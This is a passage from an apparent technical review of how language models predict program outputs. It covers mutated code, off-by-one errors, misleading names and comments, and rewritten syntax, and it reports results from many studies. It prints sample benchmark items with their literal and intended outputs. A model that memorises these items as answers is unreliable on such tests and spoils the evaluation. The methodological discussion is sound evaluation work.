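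La Malfa and colleagues compared accuracy but did not count reversions, so their scores alone cannot show that the wrong answers came from the familiar versions. Their one piece of more direct evidence is that when GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct had to complete the code of the Padovan function, its third most likely continuation belonged to Fibonacci.

An appendix to the paper contains what may be a better example of a program with two answers, apparently by accident. It reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 had zero accuracy on a more convoluted version of descending bubble sort. This is its main loop, with the list renamed `v`:

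```python
for i in reversed(range(length)):
    for j in range(i):
        v[j] = max(v[j], v[j+1])
        v[j+1] = min(v[j], v[j+1])
```

The two assignments are apparently meant to swap a pair of elements so that the larger comes first, but the first assignment overwrites `v[j]` before the second reads it, so the smaller element can be lost. Starting from `[1, 2, 3]`, the list becomes `[2, 2, 3]`, then `[2, 3, 3]`, then `[3, 3, 3]`. The literal output is therefore `[3, 3, 3]`, while the intended output is the list sorted in descending order, `[3, 2, 1]`.

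The paper describes the routine as a descending sort and scores answers against what an interpreter returns. If answers were scored that way here, a model that assumed the code sorted correctly would have failed on almost any random list by giving the list in descending order, as the paper's description suggests. A score of zero could reflect that assumption, or the model could have lost track of the loop. Recording the intended output as well as the literal one would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

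### Lazy execution and the simulation prompt

The sorting experiment in the same paper had no variations. La Malfa and colleagues used eight sorting algorithms, each in an iterative and a recursive version. All of them sort in ascending order.

The length of GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies indicated "lazy execution", in which it wrote out the sorted list without simulating the routine. A trace should get longer as the list grows, but the model wrote far less for 40 numbers than for shorter lists. La Malfa and colleagues also found that accuracy depended only weakly on how much work an algorithm does, and that the model did better with famous algorithms such as insertion sort and quicksort than with less common ones. Both findings suggest that it often wasn't simulating the code.

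Errors with repeated numbers sometimes suggested that the model had taken the shortcut. In one example, a list of 30 numbers contained 58 four times, but the model's sorted list contained it only three times. Bubble sort only swaps neighbours, so it never removes an element. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model assigned too low a probability to four identical numbers in a row to write them. This doesn't prove that the model took the shortcut, because a model could also drop a number while copying out a long trace.

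It is less clear whether GPT-4 took the same shortcut. The 2024 paper says that GPT-4 kept simulating on long lists, but the 2025 extended version, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, says that the same trends affected GPT-4 and Llama 3. A mutant of each algorithm that sorted in descending order would have settled the question, because an ascending list would then have been a reversion to the original algorithm's output.

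La Malfa and colleagues also changed the prompt to try to stop models from taking shortcuts. In their method, Chain of Simulation, they tell the model to simulate the program one instruction at a time, report the trace after each iteration, and then think step by step and give the output. On the five variations, this almost always raised accuracy over an ordinary request to think step by step, but only slightly.

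On programs with nested loops, the same prompt made GPT-4 less accurate. GPT-4 had been inferring the result from the pattern of the loops, often correctly, without going through every iteration, and having to write out the steps prevented this. A prompt that makes a model trace can therefore lower its score on ordinary programs while making that score reflect its tracing ability more closely, which is a reason to test prompts on mutants as well as originals.

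### Mutants in 2026

o3-mini left almost nothing to measure on short list functions in early 2025, and one would expect stronger reasoning models to do at least as well. The 2026 experiments with mutants mostly use other kinds of code or other questions. None of those described here reports a reversion rate, so they show how well newer models notice or follow a change, but not how strongly the original pulls on their answers.

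The compiler study by Maganti and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the closest to output prediction. Its programs are in MLIR, a framework for the intermediate code a compiler produces between source code and machine code. GPT-5.5 wrote the mutants according to 46 rules, and the researchers ran both the original and the mutant in each of 1,768 pairs. One mutant changes the starting value from minus infinity to 0 in a search for a row's largest number. On a row containing 2 and 5, both versions return 5. On a row containing −3 and −1, the original returns −1 and the mutant returns 0.

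Nine models received both programs together, along with the input. They had to predict each output and then say whether the programs were equivalent, gave different results or failed to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, labelling 92.65% of pairs correctly. But most pairs were equivalent, and many of the rest did not compile, which Gemini nearly always detected. Of the 275 pairs that ran and gave different outputs, it labelled 189 (68.73%) correctly and called 84 equivalent. All 275 differences remained when the researchers allowed for small numerical discrepancies, so rounding does not explain the misses.

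That is a substantial failure rate for a model that could compare the two programs side by side. If Gemini predicted the same output for both programs in a pair it called equivalent, at least one prediction was wrong. If that output was the original's, Gemini reverted on the mutant. Maganti and colleagues had another language model score the predicted outputs for structure and accuracy instead of counting reversions, and Gemini averaged 5.04 out of 10. They have released the predictions, so someone could still count the reversions wherever a model gave definite values.

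When a model sees two programs side by side, it may decide that they behave differently just because they look different. *SCRBench* (2026) addresses this by applying one to five edits to a program. In each non-equivalent pair, exactly one edit changes the behaviour, and the model has to identify it. This tests whether the model understands the effect of an edit, though it can answer without working out any output.

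Plein and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to predict the changed output of single mutants of programs from QuixBugs, a collection of small Python programs. The model, released in April 2025, was correct in 33.3% of cases. After training on other mutants, it reached 84.3% on its first attempt and 87.1% within five attempts. The 2,065 mutants came from only 31 programs, so the model had very likely trained on other mutants of the programs in the test. It may have learned how changes affect those programs without getting much better at tracing unfamiliar code.

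*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) applied a similar test to code summaries, checking whether a model's description of a mutant mentioned the changed behaviour. GPT-4's descriptions did so for 49.3% of mutants and GPT-5.2's for 85.3%. A summary that describes the original program is much like a reversion, but a summary can also miss the change because it is too general.

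Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs rather than the programs, making ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions. GPT-5.2, at its default settings, fell from 99.1% on the published inputs to 79.6% on the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano stayed at 97%, so the new inputs cannot have been much harder in themselves. GPT-5.2 got every input right for only 56% of the functions, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro.

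Changing the input is a different test from mutating the program, because a function that behaves as its author intended still does so on a new input. A model that relied on the function's evident purpose would often pass. The equivalent of a reversion would be answering with the output for the published input, which would suggest that the model had memorized the benchmark item.

Mutants of short functions are probably too easy for current models. A benchmark could be made harder by mutating programs like those in the October 2026 study *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* and keeping the longer-running inputs. On unmutated programs, the study's best-performing setting scored 93.0% on shorter-running inputs and 77.0% on longer-running ones. The benchmark would also need to report reversion on the original programs, because long traces leave more room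 for ordinary errors.

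## Injecting off-by-one errors

The fault in `sum_list` is an off-by-one error, a mistake that makes a loop, index or comparison start or stop one step too early or too late. Off-by-one errors suit matched pairs better than most other changes. Deleting one character, to turn `<=` into `<`, is often enough to create one, and a reader can still tell what the function is for because its name and the rest of its logic stay the same. The reader can also infer that the error is unintended, since few people would deliberately write a sum that leaves out its last number.

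Programmers also make this mistake by accident. *Using Distributed Representation of Code for Bug Detection* (2019), which presents a model trained to find off-by-one errors, describes them as among the most common software bugs and notes that the result is "not always obviously wrong". For `sum_list([4, 1, 7])`, both 5 and 12 look like reasonable totals, so nothing about the answer 12 would indicate that a model had skipped the trace.

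According to the same paper, the right operator usually depends on context, which limits the choice of programs. A function called `days_between` could correctly return 4 or 5 for the 3rd and the 7th of a month, depending on whether it counts both ends, so its intended output isn't evident when it contains an off-by-one error. Functions like `sum_list` and `binary_search` are safer because the boundary is clear from their names.

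### Where to put the error

| Place | Correct code | With the error | Task | Intended output | Literal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop start | `range(len(a))` | `range(1, len(a))` | Sum `[4, 1, 7]` | 12 | 8 |
| Loop end | `range(1, n + 1)` | `range(1, n)` | Sum the numbers from 1 to 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Comparison | `age >= 18` | `age > 18` | Count the adults in `[17, 18, 30]` | 2 | 1 |
| Index | `a[-1]` | `a[-2]` | Last element of `[4, 1, 7]` | 7 | 1 |
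| Slice | `a[:k]` | `a[:k - 1]` | First two elements of `[4, 1, 7]` | `[4, 1]` | `[4]` |

The `slice` mutant from the previous section has its error in a comparison, where `>=` was changed to `>`. Yang and colleagues also show a mutant that reads position 2 of a list instead of position 3, which changes the output from `[1]` to `[3]`. But they assembled that program at random from list operations, so nobody could tell which output was intended.

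There are four ways to make an off-by-one error in a loop over an array. Rigby, Denny and Luxton-Reilly catalogued them in 2020, using more than 22,000 submissions from 900 students learning C. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, 2024) gives their frequencies. The table shows each error in a loop that should sum `[4, 1, 7]` to 12.

| Mistake | Share of students' errors | Python version | Result in Python | Result in C |
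|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | 64.6% | `range(len(a) + 1)` | `IndexError` | Unpredictable |
| Misses the first element | 20.9% | `range(1, len(a))` | 8 | 8 |
| Misses the last element | 7.5% | `range(len(a) - 1)` | 5 | 5 |
| Reads before the start | 6.9% | `range(-1, len(a))` | 19 | Unpredictable |

Python treats position −1 as the last element, so the loop in the bottom row adds 7 twice and finishes normally. C does not check that a position is inside the array. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Array Out of Bounds*, a lab sheet for students, explains that reading past the end returns whatever the program stored next in memory, such as part of another array. The result can vary between compilers and between runs, so the program has no fixed literal output to record. In Python, the students' most common mistake makes the program crash. A benchmark in either language therefore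 has to rely mostly on the rarer mistakes.

Adam Barr's *Find the Bug* (2004), a book of incorrect programs, describes skipping the first element as a common error, but one that is less likely in Python because `range(n)` starts at 0 by default. A Python loop that starts at 1 may therefore look slightly more deliberate than one that stops too soon.

A short script can inject these errors more reliably than a language model. When MacNeil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for off-by-one errors in C programs without describing the four mistakes, 44% of the results matched none of them. One result used the loop condition `i < n--`, which lowers `n` at every check, so a loop that starts with `n` at 5 runs three times instead of five. Describing the four mistakes in the prompt reduced the share to 8%. In a parallel experiment with Java, GPT-4 often added a comment that would reveal the bug in an output-prediction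 test.

The script still needs a suitable edit. *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes* (2021) always changed `i < length` to `i <= length` to create examples for a bug detector. That works for bug detection, but in a Python loop over a list, the same change usually makes the program read past the end and crash.

### Binary search with one character removed

A binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. Yang and colleagues print a standard version among their list functions. Here is that function with `left <= right` changed to `left < right`:

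```python
def binary_search(lst, value):
    left, right = 0, len(lst) - 1
    while left < right:
        mid = left + (right - left) // 2
        if lst[mid] == value:
            return mid
        elif lst[mid] < value:
            left = mid + 1
        else:
            right = mid - 1
    return -1
```

In a search for 3 in `[1, 3, 5, 7, 9]`, the function checks position 2, finds 5 and moves `right` to 1. It then checks position 0, finds 1 and moves `left` to 1. Only position 1, which holds the 3, remains. The correct version would check it, but the faulty version continues only while `left < right`. Both are now 1, so it leaves the loop and returns −1, its signal for a missing value.

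| Value | Elements the faulty version checks | Intended output | Literal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 5, 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 5, 7 | 4 | −1 |

Only the searches for 3 and 9 distinguish the faulty version from the correct one. The two loop conditions differ only when `left` equals `right`, so the faulty version misses exactly the values that the correct version finds when one position remains. A seven-element list has four such values.

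When searching for 4, the faulty function goes through the same steps as it does for 3, checking 5 and then 1, and also returns −1. But 4 is not in the list, so −1 is the intended output too. If a model gives −1 for 4 and 1 for 3, the length of the trace cannot explain the difference. The model could still have misread `<` as `<=`, because that mistake changes the answer for 3 but not for 4.

### Choosing discriminating inputs

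The binary search suggests that, in general, an input separates the literal output from the intended one if the program reaches the altered boundary, the added, missing or shifted step changes something, and that change affects the output. A search for 5 ends before it reaches the boundary. A search for 4 reaches it, but the missing check would have failed anyway. A search for 3 meets all three conditions.

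The rule is easier to satisfy for some functions than for others. For `sum_list`, almost any list will do. A function that finds the largest number but skips the last element returns the wrong answer only when that element is larger than all the others. In a shuffled list of ten different numbers, there is a one in ten chance of that. For `age > 18`, someone in the list has to be exactly 18. Random inputs may well miss such cases, so it helps to work out the condition before generating inputs.

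The input should also give different outputs for different mistakes. On `[5, 2, 5]`, the faulty `sum_list` skips the last element and returns 7. A model that skips the first element instead also gets 7, and the benchmark marks it correct. On `[4, 1, 7]`, skipping the last element gives 5 and skipping the first gives 8.

Some mutants produce the same output as the original program on every input. Suppose a function keeps the largest number so far and replaces it whenever `x > best`. Changing this to `x >= best` makes it also replace a number with an equal one, which never affects the result. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent to its original. Language models can often judge it. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), the model-based method was right about 91% of mutants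 with a changed relational operator in Java and 84% in C. A benchmark builder can instead run each mutant and its original on a few hundred inputs, keep the mutant if any output differs, and otherwise drop it without having to prove that the two are equivalent.

Off-by-one errors that cause crashes need more care. If the binary search starts with `right = len(lst)` and keeps its correct loop condition, it still finds every value in the list, but it crashes when the value is larger than every element because it reads past the end of the list. No input makes it return a wrong position, so it cannot provide an ordinary matched pair.

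A benchmark could record the error as the literal output, but then the prompt has to allow for an error as the answer. Spiess and colleagues found that with CRUXEval's own prompt, which asks for a value, GPT-5.2 predicted only 24.6% of `IndexError` crashes and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 61.6%. When they told the models that the code might raise an exception and added an example, GPT-5.2's accuracy across all kinds of exception rose from 14.8% to 80.6%. Crashing mutants therefore belong in a separate set, if the benchmark includes them at all.

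An off-by-one error can also keep a program from finishing. If `left = mid + 1` becomes `left = mid` in the correct binary search, a search for 3 keeps checking position 0 because `left` never moves. The usual safeguard is a time limit. Spiess and colleagues stopped each program after five seconds, then confirmed by hand that the 11 that exceeded the limit contained infinite loops. A program that never finishes has no output to predict, so the simplest option is to drop it.

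### What published results separate

No study of output prediction appears to report results for off-by-one errors separately. Yang and colleagues come closest, since many of their changes to relational operators and numbers create off-by-one errors, but their scores combine all five kinds of change. It is therefore unclear whether models revert more often on off-by-one mutants than on others.

Studies of other tasks do break down their results. In *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, Li and Shin (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could spot a mismatch between a description and mutated code. They used 100 mutants for each of four kinds of change in each of six languages. One kind changes literal values, such as 10 to 9. Their example of a relational change turns `a < b` into `a >= b`, which reverses the condition instead of moving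 the boundary by one, so even these categories do not isolate off-by-one errors.

*A Systematic Approach for Assessing Large Language Models' Test Case Generation Capability* (2025) found that models including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o handled boundary values fairly well in simple conditions such as `x > 5`, but made many errors on every kind of loop. These models are old and they were writing tests, but the difference is a reason to score off-by-one errors in comparisons separately from those in loops.

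*STMutants* (2026) tested newer models on programs for industrial controllers, which run the same code in repeated cycles. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tests to distinguish mutants from the original programs. Gemini's and Claude's tests missed several mutants of one program that steps through a sequence. *STMutants* attributes this to how hard it is to follow a change at a deeply nested boundary through later cycles. If output prediction is similar, an off-by-one error whose effect appears only after many steps would make a harder item than one in `sum_list`.

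### Telling a miscount from a guess

Off-by-one errors have a drawback that most other mutations share only in part. The intended output is, by construction, one step away from the literal one, so a model can reach it by tracing the code and miscounting. This function should add the numbers from 1 to `n`:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total

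sum_to(5)
```

Python's `range(1, 5)` stops before 5, so the function adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns 10 instead of the intended 15. A model can answer 15 either by adding the numbers from 1 to 5 without following the loop, or by following the loop and mistakenly including 5.

Models do make off-by-one errors. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, list miscounted lengths as a frequent source of them. Rahmani classed 8% of Code World Model's failures on CRUXEval's output task as integer failures, in which the model lost track of how often a loop ran or where a range ended. In *CodeSense* (2025), models predicted the number of loop iterations more easily than the values after the loop, and the researchers suspect that models associate a header like `range(100)` with 100 iterations. This association could cause off-by-one errors, since it would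 give five iterations for `range(1, 5)`, which has four.

People do this too. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) describes a program that prints the German word for "pear" with the numbers 10, 6 and 2, and then the word for "apple". Many students predicted an extra line with −2, though nothing about the program's purpose calls for one. The paper traces this answer to two overlapping misconceptions, one being that a loop updates its variable before it runs its body.

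A benchmark can separate the two explanations by testing several versions of the same loop. The controls below follow from the arithmetic of the task, and no published study seems to have used them together. The table shows the outputs for `n = 5`, where the intended output is always 15.

| Loop header | Literal output | One step too many | One step too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(1, n + 1)`, correct | 15 | 21 | 10 |
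| `range(1, n)`, one step short | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| `range(1, n - 1)`, two steps short | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| `range(1, n + 2)`, one step long | 21 | 28 | 15 |

The correct version shows how often the model miscounts when its guess at the intended output matches the literal output. A model that treats the end of a range as included will answer 21 here, whereas a model that relies on the function's name will answer 15. Evaluators should count the 21s as well as the 10s. The previous section corrected for slips by subtracting the rate at which a model gives the mutant's output for the original program, here the rate of 10s. That works if slips are equally common in both directions, but a model that treats the end of a range as included will nearly always err by adding an extra number.

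Suppose a model answers 15, the intended output, on 12% of items with the one-step error. On the correct versions, it answers 10 on 1% of items and 21 on 9%. Subtracting the rate of 21s leaves a 3-point bias towards the intended output, because most of the 15s were miscounts. Subtracting the rate of 10s instead would leave 11 points and overstate the bias. This reasoning assumes that the model's rates of miscounting and guessing are the same on both versions.

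The two-step error gives a more direct measure. With `range(1, n - 1)`, the literal output is 6, and a one-step slip at the end of the loop gives 3 or 10. To reach 15 by miscounting, the model would have to add two steps. If it never does, the rate of 15s is the rate of guessing, which is 3% in this example. The estimate is also more precise, because with 300 independent items per version, the standard error of a 3% rate is about 1 percentage point, compared with about 2.5 points for the difference between 12% and 9%.

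Changing the binary search's loop condition to `left < right - 1` makes it miss every value in `[1, 3, 5, 7, 9]` except 5. A model that misreads the condition as `left < right` will predict that the search finds 1 and 7, which is also the intended result, but misses 3 and 9. Only the searches for 3 and 9 therefore distinguish this one-step misreading from a guess at the intended output.

Another check is to include loops that run one step too long. With `range(1, n + 2)`, the literal output is 21. A model that tends to add a step answers 28, while a model that guesses from the name still answers 15. Including these loops also prevents a model from doing well by assuming that every loop stops early.

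In the two-step version, `range(1, n - 1)` looks odder than `range(1, n)`, so a model may trace it more carefully or take it as deliberate. It could then answer 15 less often because it guesses less on this version, and some of its 15s on the one-step version would still be real guesses.

Slips can also be larger than one step. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how accurately models count the items in a list. When `gemma-4-26b-a4b-it` replied immediately, its most common wrong answer was ten below the true count. This answer accounted for 11 of the model's 49 errors when it wrote its answers as integers. A slip that large is impossible in a three-step loop, but it could matter in the longer loops a benchmark needs to challenge current models. For those loops, the builder would have to look at the full spread of wrong answers on correct programs before deciding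 how far to move the boundary.

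## Names, comments and redefined operators that contradict the code

Mutations change what a program does and leave its names alone. A benchmark can also do the opposite, changing the evidence of what a program is for while its behaviour stays the same. The faulty `sum_list` returns 5 on `[4, 1, 7]` under any name, but each name sets up a different expectation:

| Function name | Literal output | Output the name suggests |
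|---|---|---|
| `sum_list` | 5 | 12 |
| `sum_without_last` | 5 | 5 |
| `largest` | 5 | 7 |
| `f` | 5 | None |

Suppose that, over many such items, a model tends to give the full sum under the first name, the largest number under the third and the literal output under the last. Only the names differ, so they must have caused the answers to change. A model that miscounts the loop would answer 12 under all four names, so renaming is another way to tell a miscount from a guess.

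### Misleading names in Face/Off

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built Face/Off, a framework from September 2026, to measure how strongly names influence a model's reading of code. It renames a function's identifiers in three ways:

| Condition | Source of the new names | `sum_list` might become |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Words close in meaning, chosen with a small language model for code | `add_items` |
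| Anonymous | Numbered placeholders | `func0` |
| Misleading | An unrelated function, matched by type of identifier and order of appearance | `even_odd_count` |

Renaming can change the behaviour of a program that looks up its own names while it runs, so Shen and colleagues excluded such cases. They also checked that each renamed program had the same parsed structure as the original. They did not rename functions defined outside the snippet.

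In the four main tasks, models had to summarise a function in a sentence, decide whether a description matched it, find the function that fitted a description, or complete a half-written function. None of these tasks was output prediction. The models are also old. The larger ones were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all from 2024 or earlier.

On the matching task, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.3% with the original names to 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with misleading names. The model could simply have lost a helpful clue. To test whether misleading names lead models to a particular wrong answer, Shen and colleagues showed each model a function with two descriptions, one of the function itself and one of the function its names came from. The table shows how often each model chose the correct description.

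| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Replacing names with placeholders barely lowered the scores of three of the four models, so those models could recognise the function from its code. Misleading names still led them to choose the wrong description between 21% and 27% of the time. The models had only two descriptions to choose from, so picking at random would be wrong half the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo's score is close to that. A third, unrelated description would have shown how many of the errors were random.

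The summaries do provide such a comparison. When the code had misleading names, the summaries resembled the description of the function those names came from more than they resembled a random description. They still resembled the correct description most, so the names had only a partial effect.

In one completion task, the function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of its numbers from their mean. For `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0]` this is 1.0. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the prompt still included the line that computes the mean, but GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference, which is 0 for this list.

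Function names seem to matter most. Replacing only the function's name hurt summaries more than replacing a parameter or a local variable, even though function names appeared just 1.1 times per snippet on average. Shen and colleagues also warned models that the names might be unreliable and told them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. This narrowed the gap between results with original and misleading names but did not close it.

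It is unclear how far these results apply to output prediction. In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues asked for a variable's type, such as string or list, when the surrounding code determined it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about 3 points, and sometimes raised it. The code also determines the answer in output prediction, but working it out may take many steps, and a name offers a shortcut.

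### False comments, print statements and hints

In *CodeCrash* (2025), Lam, Wang and colleagues tested output prediction directly. They took 1,279 questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench, removed any existing comments, and added false text to the programs. They ran each altered program to confirm that its answer had not changed. The examples below show what each kind of false text could look like in the faulty `sum_list`.

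| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Misleading comment | `# This loop never changes total` |
| Misleading print statement | `print("This loop never changes total")` |
| Misleading hint | `# For this input, the result is 12` |

GPT-4o wrote the false comments, print statements and hints. The comments and print statements are general remarks that plainly contradict the code, whereas each hint is a plausible but wrong claim about the program's behaviour. The print statements change what the program displays but not its return value, which is what the questions ask for.

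The paper's earlier version, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), breaks the results down by cue. The table gives accuracy on the LiveCodeBench questions for six of the 17 models when they answered immediately. The second column of figures is for programs that have placeholders instead of names and contain no false text.

| Model | Unaltered | Placeholders | Comments | Print statements | Hints |
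|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8% | 57.1% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 51.4% | 39.7% | 44.6% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.0% | 47.9% | 31.7% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 54.9% | 45.7% | 48.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.7% | 48.2% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 40.6% | 37.7% |
| Average change, all 17 models | | −8.2 | −16.0 | −15.0 | −17.8 |
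| Average change on CRUXEval | | −2.4 | −12.0 | −12.3 | −7.1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to false comments and 32 to false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 to comments and 13 to hints. If a benchmark used only one of these cues, the choice of cue would determine which model appeared more robust.

Replacing names with placeholders lowered scores by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench but only 2.4 on CRUXEval. CRUXEval's functions are all called `f`, so there was less information to remove, and Gu and colleagues had earlier found a similarly small drop when they replaced its variable names. Together with Face/Off's results, this suggests that much of the information in names is in the function name.

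The LiveCodeBench figures may be less precise than they would be with 479 independent questions. The questions use only 85 different solutions, so a model that misreads one program can get several questions wrong.

In the final version of their paper, Lam and colleagues report that output prediction scores fell by an average of 23.2%, or 13.8% with chain of thought. These figures appear to be percentages of the original score, and to include the effects of other changes to the programs, such as adding code that never runs.

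All the models date from early 2025 or before. Even then, the three trained to reason at length, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were less affected by most of the changes than the others. They also wrote two to three times as much reasoning when the text contradicted the code. In their conference slides, Lam, Wang and colleagues describe a case in which QwQ-32B worked out the correct answer, −1, and then turned to a comment that gave 12. It tried to prove that 12 was right, could not reconcile the two answers, and kept repeating itself.

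A hint that gives a value provides a second answer to compare with the model's, much as the original program does for a mutant. If a model that had been answering −1 switches to the hint's value of 12, the hint is the obvious cause. The general comments rarely imply a definite output, so a wrong answer could come from believing the comment or from losing track of a cluttered program. An accuracy score does not distinguish these explanations, but when a hint gives a value, a benchmark could also count the answers that match it.

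### What rewriting alone costs

A mutant looks and behaves differently from the original program. If a model has memorised the original, or just has more trouble with an unusual version, its accuracy may fall after any edit. Benchmark builders can measure the effect of appearance alone by rewriting a program without changing what it does.

In one CodeCrash test, Lam and colleagues replaced the conditions in `if` and `while` statements with longer, equivalent ones, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 points.

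Much larger losses appear in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska. The paper dates from May 2025, and a later revision added GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It uses five rewrites:

| Rewrite | Example |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `arr` becomes `eAJMfVcq` |
| Mirror a comparison | `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2` |
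| Swap the branches of an `if` | The condition gains a `not`, and the two blocks change places |
| Convert a loop | `for` becomes `while`, with an explicit counter |
| Unroll a loop | The loop stops early, and a copy of its body after the loop does the remaining work |

These are some of the scores on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Mirrored | Branches swapped | Loop converted | Loop unrolled |
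|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 55.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 81.0% | 78.3% | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 76.6% | 58.5% | 50.7% | 49.1% | 18.4% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0% | 62.4% | 48.9% | 40.3% | 40.1% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 38.2% | 29.2% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 10.4% |

When loops were unrolled, all nine models in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, whether they had started at 33% or at 100%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude from the study that even the best models depend heavily on how code is written, but it would be surprising if such different models were equally sensitive to this change. The similar results may instead come from how the test was scored. If only about 30% of the programs had a loop that the rewrite could handle, and the rest counted as failures,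 a perfect model would score about 30%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored 29.0% and 29.6%.

The other structural rewrites may have the same problem, since not every program has an `if` with an `else`, or a `for` loop. Nearly every program has something to rename, and renaming raised the scores of every model except Gemini 3. That gain is also suspect, because a model may have had two chances at each program. The researchers made up to two renamed versions of each and reported the share of distinct programs that a model got right.

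The baseline also seems to depend on the set-up. Gemini 3 scored 76.8% on the original CRUXEval programs here, while Spiess and colleagues measured 99% for Gemini 3 Pro. Overall, the evidence that rewriting alone causes a large drop in scores is weak. The drop of one or two points measured in CodeCrash is a more plausible estimate for models of that period, at least for changes to conditions.

In another part of the study, programmers checked for guessing more directly by reading the models' explanations for every correct answer on LiveCodeBench and judging whether the reasoning was sound. They found flawed reasoning behind 55% of Llama 3.2's correct answers and 10% of Qwen2.5-Coder's, but only 0.2% of GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3's. Judging by the written reasoning, lucky guesses were common among small models from 2024 and very rare among large ones from late 2025.

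### Crossing names with mutations

Mutants show that something familiar pulls a model away from the literal output, but not whether the pull comes from the names or from the shape of the code. A benchmark can separate the two by testing each program in four versions:

| | Descriptive names | Anonymous names |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | `sum_list` returns 12 | `f` returns 12 |
| Mutant | `sum_list` returns 5 | `f` returns 5 |

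Existing studies have covered parts of this table. Yang and colleagues kept descriptive names on their list functions, while La Malfa and colleagues removed the names from their classic algorithms. The two studies used different programs and models, so their results can't be combined into one table.

Suppose a model gives the output of the other program in the matched pair at these rates:

| | Descriptive names | Anonymous names |
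|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1% | 2% |
| Mutant | 26% | 12% |

With descriptive names, the reversion rate is 25 points higher on mutants than on originals. If slips are equally likely in both directions, this difference is the total influence of the familiar program. With anonymous names, the difference is 10 points, which must come from the code itself, such as a loop that looks like an ordinary sum. The names account for the other 15 points.

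Comparing accuracy across the four versions can also show why removing names affects a model. If accuracy falls on originals and rises on mutants, the model was using names in place of tracing. If it falls by the same amount on both, placeholders probably just make the code harder to follow, since a reader has to remember what `var0` and `var1` hold. CodeCrash's placeholder condition cannot distinguish these two explanations because it tests anonymous names only on originals.

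The anonymous versions need placeholder variable names too, because `total` also suggests a sum. For the mutant called `f`, recording 12 as the familiar program's output is safer than recording it as the intended output.

Misleading names would add a third column. If the faulty function is named `largest`, then on `[4, 1, 7]` a correct trace gives 5, the familiar loop suggests 12, and the name suggests 7, so a wrong answer indicates its likely source. A miscount could still produce 12, so the controls for off-by-one errors are still needed.

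### Changing the rules of the language

Another method keeps the program the same but changes what its symbols mean. It goes back to at least two papers from 2023. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked models to predict the output of Python programs as if list positions started at 1. Under that rule, `[4, 1, 7][1]` is 4, while ordinary Python gives 1. GPT-4 and the other models did worse under this rule than under the usual one.

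In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues began programs with a line that swaps two of Python's built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print([4, 1, 7])` returns 3 and displays nothing. Models asked to continue code with this swap tended to prefer continuations that used the functions in their normal roles, and larger models often had a stronger preference. The swap is valid in standard Python, unlike one-based indexing, so a standard interpreter gives the literal output.

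Operators can change meaning inside an ordinary program as well. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, give this Python example, slightly reformatted here:

```python
class X:
    def __init__(self, v):
        self.v = v
    def __add__(self, other):
        return X(self.v - other.v)

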